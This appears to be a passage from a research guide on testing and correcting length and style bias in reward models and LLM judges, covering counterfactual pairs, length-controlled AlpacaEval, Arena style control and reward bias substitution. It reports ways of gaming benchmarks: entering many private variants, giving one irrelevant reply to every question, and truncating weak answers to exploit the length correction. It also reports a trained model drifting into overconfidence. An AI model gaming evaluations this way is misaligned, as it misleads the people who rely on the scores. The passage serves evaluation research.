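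A developer can also apply best-of-n to whole models by entering many versions and publishing the winner. Willison quotes a critical study of the leaderboard, which identified 27 private variants that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4. Arena replied that such testing adds only about 11 rating points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that this gain shrinks to nothing as new votes come in. An 11-point lead means winning about 51.6% of contests.

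That reply holds when a variant wins by luck, because later voters will correct a rating inflated by generous early voters. But if the variant wins because voters like emoticons and long answers, later voters will probably like them too, and more votes will only make the rating look more certain.

Leaderboards judged by language models can fail even more completely. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that got top-ranked results on three of them by giving the same irrelevant reply to every question.

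## How to test a scorer for surface bias

An evaluator can test a scorer for surface bias before using it to select answers or train a model. The procedure has six steps:

1. List the surface features that could affect the score.
2. Check whether the preferred answers in the scorer's training data have more of any feature than the rejected ones.
3. Build counterfactual pairs, which are two versions of one answer that differ in a single feature.
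4. Ask people to judge the same pairs.
5. Calculate how often the scorer chooses the version with more of the feature, and how often it disagrees with the people.
6. Test whether the scorer still responds to real differences in content.

### Listing features and checking the data

Length, hedges, boosters, citations, formatting and tone are reasonable features to test first. Zhou and colleagues test judges for 12 biases, including one that depends on an answer's position rather than its wording. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) counts smaller details, such as lines that begin with a dash and words in capital letters, and searches for stock refusal phrases.

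The list of features to test should include more than the ones people say they care about. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), participants stated their priorities and rated chatbot answers. Length had the strongest association with the ratings, but the survey of priorities had not asked about it.

The data check compares the preferred answers with the rejected ones, feature by feature. Puri and Prakash (2026) give a useful example in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*. They studied what happens when someone trains a reward model to prefer harmful advice. As a harmless comparison, they also trained the model on 1,000 pairs of medical answers in which both answers were sound and the label favoured the politer one.

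| | Politer answer (preferred) | Other answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length | 138.5 tokens | 107.2 tokens | 29% longer |
| Hedges per answer | 6.05 | 4.43 | 37% more |
| Exclamation marks | in 41% of pairs | none | |

The labels were meant to teach politeness, but a reward model could also reduce its training error by rewarding length, hedges or exclamation marks, and the pairs contained nothing to correct this. The politer answers also tended to be less specific, so a model could learn to reward vague advice too. In one pair about afternoon headaches, the rejected answer named caffeine withdrawal and eye strain as possible causes, and the politer one named neither.

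Puri and Prakash found signs of this in the model based on Llama. They tested it on 799 other pairs, each with one harmful and one sound answer. The correlation between the difference in reward and the difference in hedges rose from 0.07 before training on politeness to 0.26 after. The original model never scored the harmful answer higher, but the politeness-trained one did in 9.5% of pairs. The harmful answers in this set had more hedges on average, which may be part of the reason. They were also more reassuring, so the model may have learned to reward reassurance instead.

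An imbalance does not prove that a scorer is biased, but it tells the evaluator which features to test first.

### Building the pairs

The padded pairs for length and EMBER's plain and hedged answers are counterfactual pairs. Such pairs work only if the two versions are otherwise alike. A program can insert or delete hedges and stock phrases, but to change length or tone, evaluators usually have a language model rewrite the answer, and the model tends to change other things too.

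Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, demonstrated the problem with film reviews. They added typing errors only to reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to change whether each review began with a vowel and to leave everything else alone. A reward model has reason to penalise typing errors but not an opening vowel. GPT-4o corrected the errors anyway. For one review, the rewards were:

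| Version | Begins with a vowel | Typing errors | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | yes | yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | no | no | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | yes | no | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the rewrite suggests that an opening vowel lowers the score by 2 points. Comparing the two rewrites gives the right answer, zero, because GPT-4o has cleaned up both. The second rewrite is needed because it puts the feature back while keeping the rewriter's side effects, which then cancel out. Across the whole experiment, the error from a single rewrite grew as Reber and colleagues added more typing errors, while the estimate from the double rewrite stayed near zero. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

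The side effects cancel only if the rewriter makes similar unintended changes in both directions and those changes affect the reward by the same amount whether or not the feature is present. The first condition may fail in practice. *RewardExplainer* (2026) had two language models rate simple rewrites out of 10. Rewrites that added a feature averaged about 9.4 with both raters, but those that removed one averaged 8.0 and 8.4. Length is an obvious risk, because a model may add facts when it lengthens an answer and drop them when it shortens one.

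Some mistakes are easy to catch automatically. *DynaCF* (2026) discards a rewrite that is empty, is identical to the original or shares too few words with it, and in some subjects it also discards one that does not preserve the numbers. These checks would catch a rewrite that moved Chaucer's birth from the 1340s to 1400, but probably not one that replaced London with Canterbury, so a person should read a sample. *VoirDire* (2026) concludes that unintended changes are tolerable if their effect is small compared with that of the feature itself.

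### Comparing the scorer with people

A scorer that prefers the longer version of an answer is not necessarily wrong, since people may prefer it too. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, therefore collected human votes on their counterfactual pairs. They tested four reward models and three LLM judges on five features:

- length
- structure, meaning list formatting
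- jargon
- sycophancy, meaning agreement with the user
- vagueness, meaning many general statements in place of a few specific ones

The test used 100 queries for each feature. The queries for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. The sycophancy queries expressed an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques, and the vagueness queries were about research on language processing. GPT-4o answered each query, rewrote its answer to exaggerate the feature, and then rewrote that version to reduce the feature. The test compared the two rewrites and left out the original answer.

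Three people judged each pair, with ties allowed, and the majority decided. The vagueness pairs needed specialist knowledge, so three of the researchers judged those. They presumably knew what the study was testing, so their judgments are less independent.

Bharadwaj and colleagues report two rates. *Skew* is the share of pairs in which the scorer prefers the version with the exaggerated feature. *Miscalibration* is the share in which the scorer and the human majority disagree. (This is a different use of the word from calibration in the sense of matching confidence to accuracy.) For N pairs,

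skew = (1/N) × Σ mᵢ

miscalibration = (1/N) × Σ |mᵢ − hᵢ|

Here mᵢ is 1 if the scorer gives the exaggerated version of pair i the higher score and 0 otherwise, and hᵢ is 1 if most people prefer that version and 0 otherwise, including when people are tied.

The ten pairs below are constructed. Each has a short and a long version of one answer.

| Pair | Change in score when longer | Human votes for longer | Scorer (m) | People (h) | Disagree |
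|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.2 | 3 of 3 | 1 | 1 | |
| 2 | +0.5 | 2 of 3 | 1 | 1 | |
| 3 | +0.9 | 2 of 3 | 1 | 1 | |
| 4 | +0.6 | 1 of 3 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| 5 | +1.2 | 0 of 3 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| 6 | +0.3 | 1 of 3 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| 7 | +0.9 | 0 of 3 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| 8 | −0.5 | 2 of 3 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 9 | −1.1 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 | |
| 10 | −0.4 | 1 of 3 | 0 | 0 | |

The scorer rates the longer version higher in seven of the ten pairs, so its skew is 70%. People prefer the longer version in four, so the human skew is 40%. The scorer and the people disagree on five pairs, so miscalibration is 50%.

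An evaluator needs to measure both skew and miscalibration. Suppose another scorer preferred the longer version only in pairs 4 to 7. Its skew would be 40%, the same as the human skew, and a report that gave only skew would make it look unbiased. But it would disagree with people on pairs 1 to 8, a miscalibration of 80%.

In the study, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs on average. They preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time, while people preferred it 33.7% of the time. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. The models' strongest preference was for the structured version, which they chose in 89.5% of pairs, but people chose it about as often, and the models disagreed with the majority in only about 15% of those pairs. The LLM judges differed most from people on length and vagueness. They also chose the sycophantic version about 75–85% of the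 time, compared with about 50% for people.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also measured how strongly the difference in each feature between two answers correlated with which answer was chosen. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people. The models tended to score answers higher when they had more of these features, whereas people had a slight tendency to prefer answers with less of them.

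Some of the 39.4% may be disagreement among people rather than error by the models, so a scorer could hardly be expected to reach zero. The paper's agreement figures imply that only 14 of the 89 length pairs with a clear majority were unanimous. Averaged over the five features, about 22% of individual human votes went against the majority. That figure slightly understates how often a person disagrees with the others, because each person's vote helped decide the majority.

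### Retraining on counterfactual pairs

The bias may have come from the training data. All four reward models were trained on Skywork, a collection of preference pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the pairs and found that when only one answer was structured, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

They tried to fix this with new training pairs. They took Skywork pairs in which neither answer had a given feature and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to add it. The original preferred answer stayed preferred, so the models had examples in which the answer with the feature was rejected. For each feature, they retrained the models on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs, in some cases with extra examples from Chatbot Arena.

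Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and the human skew fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on the general RewardBench test hardly changed. The average conceals large differences between the features:

| Feature | Change in miscalibration (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
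| Length | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Structure | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly larger than chance would explain. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the small increases for structure and sycophancy to overcorrection. The models had not favoured either feature more than people did, so teaching them to reject it moved them away from human preferences. A developer should therefore compare a scorer's preferences with people's before deciding which features to train against.

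### Testing for substance as well as style

A scorer that gave every answer a 5 would have no surface bias, but it also couldn't tell good answers from bad ones. An audit therefore also needs pairs that differ in content, such as the truncated pairs used to test length bias.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, built such a two-sided test for judges that score ideas for scientific research. They took 600 ideas from conference papers and had a language model write several versions of each. Some changed only the style, for example by making the description wordier, more confident or more visionary. Others changed the content by adding substance, removing it or introducing a logical flaw. A third group combined the two, such as an empty idea in grand language. The test has three measures:

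- **Style Bias Index (SBI)** is the average size of the difference between the score of a restyled idea and the score of a neutral paraphrase. Lower is better. (The published formula also subtracts the plain version's score from both, which cancels out.)
- **Substance Recognition Rate (SRR)** is the share of pairs in which the idea with better content gets the higher score. Higher is better, and a tie counts as a failure.
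- **Adversarial Win Rate (AWR)** is the share of pairs in which a good idea in plain language scores higher than a weak idea in impressive language. Higher is better.

Four general-purpose judges averaged 0.566 on SBI, 0.504 on SRR and 0.554 on AWR, so they gave the better content a higher score only about half the time. Individual judges varied widely. With no background literature to consult, Qwen3.5-4B scored 0.86 on SRR and Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.02. Random scores with few ties would give about 0.5, so Llama must have given many tied scores or systematically preferred the worse content.

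SBI alone is not enough to judge a scorer. When OpenReviewer, a model trained to review scientific papers, also received background literature from the idea's field, it had an excellent-looking SBI of 0.078, but its SRR and AWR were both zero. Ji and colleagues interpret this as a collapse in which the model gives nearly every idea the same score.

Asking the judges to consider the influence of style before scoring made little difference (0.581, 0.551 and 0.571). Ji and colleagues then trained a separate model to identify each idea's style and warn the judge about it. This raised SRR to 0.759 and AWR to 0.899, but SBI improved only to 0.501. The judges became much better at recognising content but remained almost as sensitive to style, which a test of style alone would not have shown.

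SBI probably overstates the bias somewhat. It uses the absolute value of each score difference, so random variation in a judge's scores also raises it. Clarity scores changed most, by 1.185 points on average, but a wordy description may actually be less clear. Human checkers also found that about 7% of the restyled ideas did not fully preserve the original content.

### Estimating several effects at once

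Counterfactual pairs isolate one feature, but evaluators often have many ordinary comparisons in which the answers differ in many ways. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes a regression framework for such data, developed at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. According to the institute's *LLM judges on trial*, the framework's advantage is that researchers can assess the judge and answer their main question, such as which AI system is better, in the same analysis.

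For pairwise comparisons, let p be the probability that a grader chooses the first answer. The model is

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁(pair of systems) + β₂(grader) + β₃(grader) × length difference

β₁ estimates which system tends to win. β₂ estimates how often each grader picks the first answer, and β₃ estimates how much its choice depends on length. Human and automated graders have separate values, so an evaluator can compare them.

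Suppose a judge's β₃ is 0.3 for every 100 extra tokens. If the other terms are zero, the judge would choose an answer 100 tokens longer with probability 1 / (1 + e^−0.3), or about 57%. The framework is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values instead of a single estimate. If the 95% credible interval for β₃ ran from 0.1 to 0.5, then given the model and the data, the true probability would have a 95% chance of being between 52% and 62%.

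A positive β₃ is not enough to show bias, because the model adjusts for which systems wrote the answers but not for the quality of each answer. Comparing the judge with people on the same pairs is more informative. If β₃ is 0.3 for the judge and 0.25 for people, the judge mostly shares their preference. If β₃ is zero for people, the judge's preference needs another explanation.

The same approach works for scores from 1 to 10, where it can separate a strict judge from an inconsistent one. A judge that scores every answer two points lower than people do will agree poorly with them on many standard measures, but may still put the answers in the right order. Dubois and colleagues estimate each grader's average strictness, remove it, and recalculate the agreement. If agreement rises sharply, most of the disagreement came from strictness. All their examples use simulated data, so they show how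 the method works, not how biased real judges are. The code is in a free package called HiBayes. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a ready-made tool for testing LLM judges from RAND, a research organisation.

### A length-only baseline

Every audit should include a scorer that always chooses the longer answer and another that always chooses the shorter. They take a few minutes to write and show how much of a judge's apparent skill length could explain. In the length pairs from Bharadwaj and colleagues, people preferred the longer version only 33.7% of the time, so always choosing the shorter one would match the human result in roughly two thirds of pairs, depending on how ties are counted. A judge would have to match the human result more often than that to improve on the simple scorer.

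Suppose people prefer the longer answer in 65% of an evaluator's test pairs, and a judge agrees with people in 70% of pairs. The judge is only five points better than a rule that always picks the longer answer, but that doesn't show how it makes its choices. The evaluator should calculate the judge's agreement separately for the pairs where people preferred the shorter answer, because the length rule is always wrong on those. A judge that agrees with people on 70% of those pairs is using something other than length. One that agrees on 33% of them and 90% of the rest has the same overall result but mostly follows length.

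The baseline has to use the evaluator's own data because the influence of length varies. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, length had the strongest association with ratings. But when both answers came from the same model, the combined weights for length and the other text features predicted people's preferences in only 54.8% of 17,908 pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

### How many pairs are enough

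For a rate p measured on n pairs, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a rate near 50%, the margin of error is about 31 percentage points with ten pairs, 10 points with 100 and 3 points with 1,000. The ten-pair example above therefore illustrates the arithmetic but is too small for judging a scorer. Even with 100 pairs, a scorer that chose the longer version 60 times could have a true rate from about 50% to 70%, so it might have almost no preference for length. Dubois and colleagues caution that standard intervals like these often understate the uncertainty when data are limited.

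Comparing two scorers is harder still, because if each is tested on a different set of 100 pairs, the margin of error on the difference is about 14 points. Most of the intervals in the retraining table are similar, extending 13 to 15 points on either side of the estimate.

Testing both scorers on the same pairs can reduce the margin of error if the analysis accounts for the pairing. Suppose a scorer disagrees with people on 45 of 100 pairs before a repair and on 35 afterwards. Treating the results as two separate samples gives this 10-point improvement a margin of 13.5 points, so it could be chance. But if the repair corrected 12 verdicts and spoiled 2, a paired analysis gives a margin of only about 7 points, so the repair probably helped. An evaluator should keep the verdict on every pair, because the paired margin cannot be calculated from the two totals alone.

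## How to correct for length and style

If a test shows that a scorer favours long or heavily formatted answers, an evaluator can adjust the scorer's results or change the scorer. To adjust the results, the evaluator estimates how the comparisons would have turned out if the answers had been alike in length and format. Ways to change the scorer include retraining it on counterfactual pairs, removing a length direction from it, and deducting points for length. A developer who plans to train a model on the scores needs to change the scorer, because adjusting a leaderboard does not change which answers are rewarded in training.

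### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 instructions of the kind people give a chatbot. The tested model and a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, respond to each instruction. A judge based on GPT-4 Turbo then gives the probability that the tested model's response is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* how much length could change a model's win rate. (This is a different team from that of *Skewed Score*, whose first author is also called Dubois.) Telling the baseline model to give as much detail as possible raised its win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50% to 64.3%, and telling it to be concise lowered the rate to 22.9%.

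Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if the tested model's answers were as long as the baseline's. It has four steps:

1. Collect the judge's verdicts on many models' answers to the 805 instructions.
2. Use all the models together to estimate how difficult each instruction is for the baseline.
3. For each tested model, fit a logistic regression that predicts the verdicts from the model, the instruction and the difference in length.
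4. Set the length term to zero, predict the probability of winning on every instruction again, and average the results.

The regression has the form

P(tested model preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(quality + length + instruction))

The quality term is a single number for each model. The instruction term allows for a model that does better on some tasks than on others. The length term is

length = φ × tanh(d / s)

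where d is the tested answer's length minus the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of these differences, and φ is a weight that the regression estimates. The tanh function flattens out, so each further increase in length matters less.

Suppose for one instruction the quality term is 0.2, the length term is 0.6 and the instruction term is zero. The sum is 0.8, which gives a raw win rate of 69%. Setting the length term to zero leaves 0.2, which gives a controlled win rate of 55%. The model is still ahead, but 14 of its 19 points above 50% came from length.

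A length term of 0.6 could come from a φ of 0.79 and an answer one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. With the same φ, the term would be 0.76 at two standard deviations, and no answer, however long, could raise it above 0.79.

The correction made win rates less sensitive to instructions about length:

| Model | Concise: raw | Concise: controlled | Standard: raw | Standard: controlled | Detailed: raw | Detailed: controlled |
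|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 41.9% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 64.3% | 51.6% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% | 21.6% | 15.8% | 30.2% | 23.2% | 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 18.2% | 15.7% | 25.3% | 24.4% | 30.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 23.0% | 18.3% | 23.7% | 24.6% | 23.2% |

The differences almost disappeared for Mixtral, but Claude 2.1 still scored 12 points higher with detailed answers than with concise ones. Some of that gap may be deserved, since a concise answer can leave out something useful.

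A length correction also lets developers cheat in a new way, by cutting a model's weaker answers to a few characters. The model then loses mainly when its answers are very short, so the regression attributes the losses to length and removes them. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7% but the length-controlled rate was 25.9%. They added regularisation, a penalty on large values of φ, so that the regression attributes poor results to quality before length. This lowered the controlled rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

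The correction also brought AlpacaEval closer to human rankings in 2024. Across 38 models, its rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, the highest of any benchmark known to Dubois and colleagues. The improvement could have been due to chance (p = 0.07).

Later comparisons were less favourable. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, tested the benchmark on 20 leading models and found a correlation of 0.92 with Arena's ranking and 0.88 with Arena's style-adjusted ranking for hard prompts. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, cite a test in which one model's length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29% when only the requested length changed. They treat the control as partial. They and other researchers still used the benchmark in 2026 to compare training methods, but it is less useful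 for ranking current models because its baseline dates from November 2023.

### Style control on leaderboards

The same kind of correction works for human votes. On August 28, 2024, LMSYS (2024), which then ran Chatbot Arena, announced a version of its ranking that adjusts for length and formatting. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang call this *style control* in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*.

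The ordinary ranking fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes. Style control adds four terms:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄))

Here a and b are the strengths of the two models. The four z values measure how the answers differ in length, headings, bold text and lists, and the γ values are the weights that best fit the votes. The leaderboard then ranks the models by strength alone.

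The calculation divides the difference in length between the two answers by their combined length. A 520-token answer and a 500-token answer differ by 20/1,020, or 0.02, while a 40-token answer and a 20-token answer differ by 20/60, or 0.33. The 20 extra tokens count for more in the shorter pair because they are much more noticeable there.

Style control estimates one length weight for all models, whereas AlpacaEval estimates a separate one for each. Cutting one model's bad answers short should therefore affect the shared weight much less. The disadvantage is that style control applies the same correction to a model that pads its answers and one that uses the extra words to explain.

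In the first results, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. Length had by far the largest effect of the four features.

Li, Chiang and colleagues applied the same method to Arena-Hard-Auto, where the judge is a language model. They then tried to raise Llama-3.1-70B's score by changing its instructions.

| Instruction to the model | Score without style control | Score with style control |
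|---|---|---|
| None | 44.5 | 41.7 |
| More detail | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| More Markdown formatting | 44.9 | 34.9 |
| No Markdown formatting | 37.5 | 39.9 |
| Chatty | 44.3 | 39.5 |

Asking for more detail raised the score by nine points without style control and lowered it slightly with style control. Extra Markdown formatting made almost no difference without style control, but with style control the formatted answers scored 6.8 points below the ordinary ones. Either the instruction made the content worse or the correction subtracted too much. The researchers conclude that nobody can game the controlled scores through length or Markdown, but the experiment shows only that these particular instructions failed to raise them.

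Style control also raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Arena's style-controlled ranking from 0.95 to 0.99. This is good evidence that the judge and the voters agree once both are adjusted in the same way, but it doesn't show that the adjustment is right, because any credit it wrongly removed would be missing from both rankings.

Style control has since become standard on Arena, as the site is now called. LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena* page, which tracks the scores, lists it as the default view of the main text leaderboard on October 28, 2026. According to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, however, the site made the ordinary Bradley–Terry ranking the default for the search leaderboard in August 2025, because style affected votes on search answers differently.

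Arena's *Product Changelog* records two further additions in July 2026: a ranking that also takes factual accuracy into account, and automatic rankings by reward models based on millions of votes. Those reward models need testing for length bias like any others. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a competing leaderboard that adjusts for length, Markdown and loading time, which can affect a vote even though it isn't part of the answer.

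### Does the correction remove deserved credit?

A length correction can take away credit that a chatbot deserves. Suppose a user asks about a medicine's side effects. One chatbot explains all four, and another explains only two. The first answer is longer because it is more complete. The correction estimates how the first answer would have scored if it were as long as the second, but at that length it might have had to leave out two side effects.

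In the worked example, if half of the 0.6 length term came from useful content and half from padding, the fair total would be 0.5, which gives a win rate of 62%. The regression does not measure this split, so its results do not show whether the right figure is 55%, 62% or 69%.

There is evidence that longer answers partly deserve their higher rewards. Lamparth and colleagues cite Hu and colleagues (2025), who found that part of the correlation between length and reward reflects real information. They also cite Bu and colleagues (2025), who studied two ways of reducing a reward model's reliance on length. Both lowered the model's overall accuracy at predicting preferences and more than doubled its failure rate on prompts where annotators preferred the longer answer.

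Defenders of length control can reply that it still gives some credit for completeness. If a model's answers are more complete than the baseline's at the same length, the quality term captures that advantage. AlpacaEval's correlation with Chatbot Arena also supports the correction, because it stayed the same or improved once the correction was applied. Arena's voters were free to reward complete answers, so the correlation should have fallen if the correction had mainly removed deserved credit.

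Correcting for length can still take credit from a model whose answers are more complete because they are longer. The voters also had their own preference for length, so they are an imperfect standard. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang acknowledge that their analysis is observational and that a third factor, such as explaining a reasoning problem step by step, may make answers both longer and better. They hoped to run randomised trials to separate the effects of length and quality.

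An evaluator can do something similar on a smaller scale with padded and truncated pairs. If a judge often prefers padding that adds no information, that is a good reason to correct for length. If it prefers longer answers only when they contain more information, the correction will probably do harm. Publishing the win rates with and without the correction also helps, because a large gap between them is a reason to look at what the extra words contain.

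The correction can also depend on the question. Bu and colleagues trained a reward model to give length more weight on prompts that call for a long answer. A GPT-4o judge preferred the resulting language model's answers in 37% of comparisons and the uncorrected version's in 28%, although the corrected version's answers were shorter (228 tokens against 261). The result comes from a single training run, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

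### A length penalty that moved the problem

Correcting a score is riskier when a developer then trains a model on it. When a correction reduces one bias, such as the reward for length, the model can learn to exploit a related one instead. Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution*.

They tested this on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model with 3 billion parameters. The reward came from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, minus a penalty for length:

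reward = reward model's score − λ × tokens / 100

The penalty strength λ was 0, 4 or 8. At 8, cutting 25 tokens from an answer was worth 2 points. For each training prompt, the model wrote four answers, and training made those with above-average rewards more likely. The team did four 600-step training runs at each value of λ, each with a different random seed. They used a KL penalty to keep the model close to the original.

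They then tested it on 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, which the model answers in its own words, and 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which tests general knowledge. The model also stated how likely each trivia answer was to be right.

| Measure | Original model | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
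| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Separation of right from wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

The AUROC is based on the model's stated confidence, and 0.5 again means no better than guessing. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy.

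The penalty had the intended effect on length, but at the strongest setting the model got far fewer trivia questions right, was slightly more confident, and was worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have missed these problems. Calibration error rose mostly because accuracy fell by 15 points, while confidence rose by only 4.

Training without the penalty left all of these measures close to their original values, so the penalty caused the damage. The size of the effect is uncertain because results varied across the four runs at λ = 8, with a 95% interval for trivia accuracy of 0.29 to 0.52. At λ = 4 the measures changed in the same direction, but the changes were about as large as chance alone could produce.

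The cause of the overconfidence is also less certain than the effect. Lamparth and colleagues think the penalty discouraged hedges because they take up space, and that the reward model already favoured confident answers. That fits earlier findings about reward models, but they did not test whether their reward model's preference for confidence caused the change. They also did not check whether the language model refused more questions, though they consider this unlikely. The experiment used one language model, one reward model and one set of training prompts, and a single LLM judge marked the trivia answers.

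The team also tested for sycophancy by asking the model whether it was sure and counting how often it abandoned a right answer. They found no significant change, but the original model already abandoned right answers 65% of the time, which left less room for an increase.

Sycophancy is still worth watching, because a length penalty could favour it. In a separate analysis, the team examined 14,375 responses by eight models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the post. This is only a correlation, and it did not appear when the models gave a simple verdict on who was at fault.

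### Why a fixed test set cannot settle the matter

Evaluators usually check a corrected reward model by running it on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that, in general, no score calculated from such a set can show whether a bias is gone or has moved to another feature. This is true even if evaluators know the exact quality of every answer in the set.

Training changes the answers of the model it starts from, not the answers in the test set. If that model's short answers also tend to be confident, training that no longer rewards length will make its answers both shorter and more confident. This effect won't show up in a test set where length and confidence are unrelated.

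The following example adapts their proof. A reward model adds up length, confidence and quality, each measured in standard deviations, and the correction deletes length from the sum. The three are unrelated in the test set, so every test shows that the correction removed length and changed nothing else. A developer then trains four starting models with the corrected reward. With a KL penalty of strength 1, deleting length shifts average confidence and average quality by the negative of each one's correlation with length in the starting model's answers.

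| Result of the correction | Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias removed | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Bias removed, with a side effect | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Bias moved to confidence | −0.5 | 0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 |
| Correction went too far | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

The changes are relative to training on the uncorrected reward. All four rows have the same reward model, correction and test results, but the correction improves quality in two rows and lowers it in the other two.

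The theorem shows that fixed tests can miss a bias that has moved, but it doesn't show that they usually do. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with ten reward models in which accuracy on a standard test set predicted the results of optimisation fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. Their proof also assumes that the test answers differ from the starting model's own. If the test answers come from that model, an evaluator can estimate the effect of training by giving more weight to answers with high rewards, but the estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the model rarely wrote before.

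A second theorem shows that an evaluator can distinguish the four results in the table by measuring both quality and the other surface features in the models' answers *after* optimisation, with and without the correction.

### Re-testing published corrections

The team re-tested two published corrections on five reward models, using each model to choose the best of 64 answers. The first correction removes a length direction. The second, post-hoc reward calibration (Huang and colleagues, 2025), fits a curve of reward against length across all the answers and subtracts it from the rewards.

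Best-of-n only compares answers to the same prompt, and among those answers calibration increased the average size of the correlation between length and reward. It rose from 0.103 to 0.116 on AlpacaEval prompts and from 0.076 to 0.096 on GSM8K math problems. Calibration appeared very effective when the correlation was measured over all answers to all AlpacaEval prompts, where its average size fell from 0.316 to 0.037.

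Suppose, for example, that answers to essay prompts average 400 words and a reward of 4, while answers to factual questions average 100 words and a reward of 1. Among answers to the same prompt, length doesn't affect reward. Across all the answers, reward rises by one point per 100 words, so the correction subtracts that amount. A 450-word essay now scores a point less than an equally good 350-word essay, although the original reward model scored them the same.

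On AlpacaEval, calibration made the chosen answers significantly worse for two reward models and better for two, and made no clear difference for the fifth. All the changes were under 2 percentage points. On GSM8K, average accuracy fell from 62.1% to 61.2%, mostly because AllenAI-Llama-8B dropped 3.6 points. Removing the length direction improved the AlpacaEval choices for four reward models but made them worse for AllenAI-Llama-8B, where the corrected choices won only 46.2% of comparisons.

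This comparison has three weaknesses. Fein and Lamparth were testing calibration against their own method, which removes the length direction. They left calibration at its default strength instead of tuning it for each reward model. The AlpacaEval results are length-controlled win rates, which still depend partly on length. Huang and colleagues' own tests were more favourable to calibration, with an average gain of 2.9 points on the RewardBench test set across 33 reward models and higher length-controlled win rates after training.

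### What earlier studies measured

Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published works on reducing biases in preference training. They looked for evidence that answers had improved after optimisation and that no other unwanted feature had changed.

- Five showed a fall in quality in at least one setting. For two of these, the evidence came from the re-test above.
- Twelve reported better answers after optimisation, but did not measure enough other features to rule out a moved bias.
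- Thirteen did not isolate the correction's effect on the quality of the optimised model's answers.

None of the 30 provided all the evidence needed, and none measured confidence after optimisation. The twelve corrections with better answers may well have succeeded, but a gain on one measure doesn't rule out a loss on another. MMLU, for example, didn't show the fall in trivia accuracy.

### Checking a correction after optimisation

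The researchers' main advice is to optimise a model against the corrected scorer before trusting the scorer. The evaluator can do this with a short training run or with best-of-n, which takes less compute. The evaluator should then repeat the procedure with the uncorrected scorer and compare the two sets of answers on at least quality, length, confidence and sycophancy, judging quality by a method independent of the reward.

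They also recommend three further checks:

- Repeat the comparison with at least two starting models from different families, since the same correction can help one and harm another.
- Report how widely the rewards vary before and after the correction. Halving every reward leaves all the rankings unchanged, but it makes the KL penalty twice as strong by comparison, so training will change the model less.
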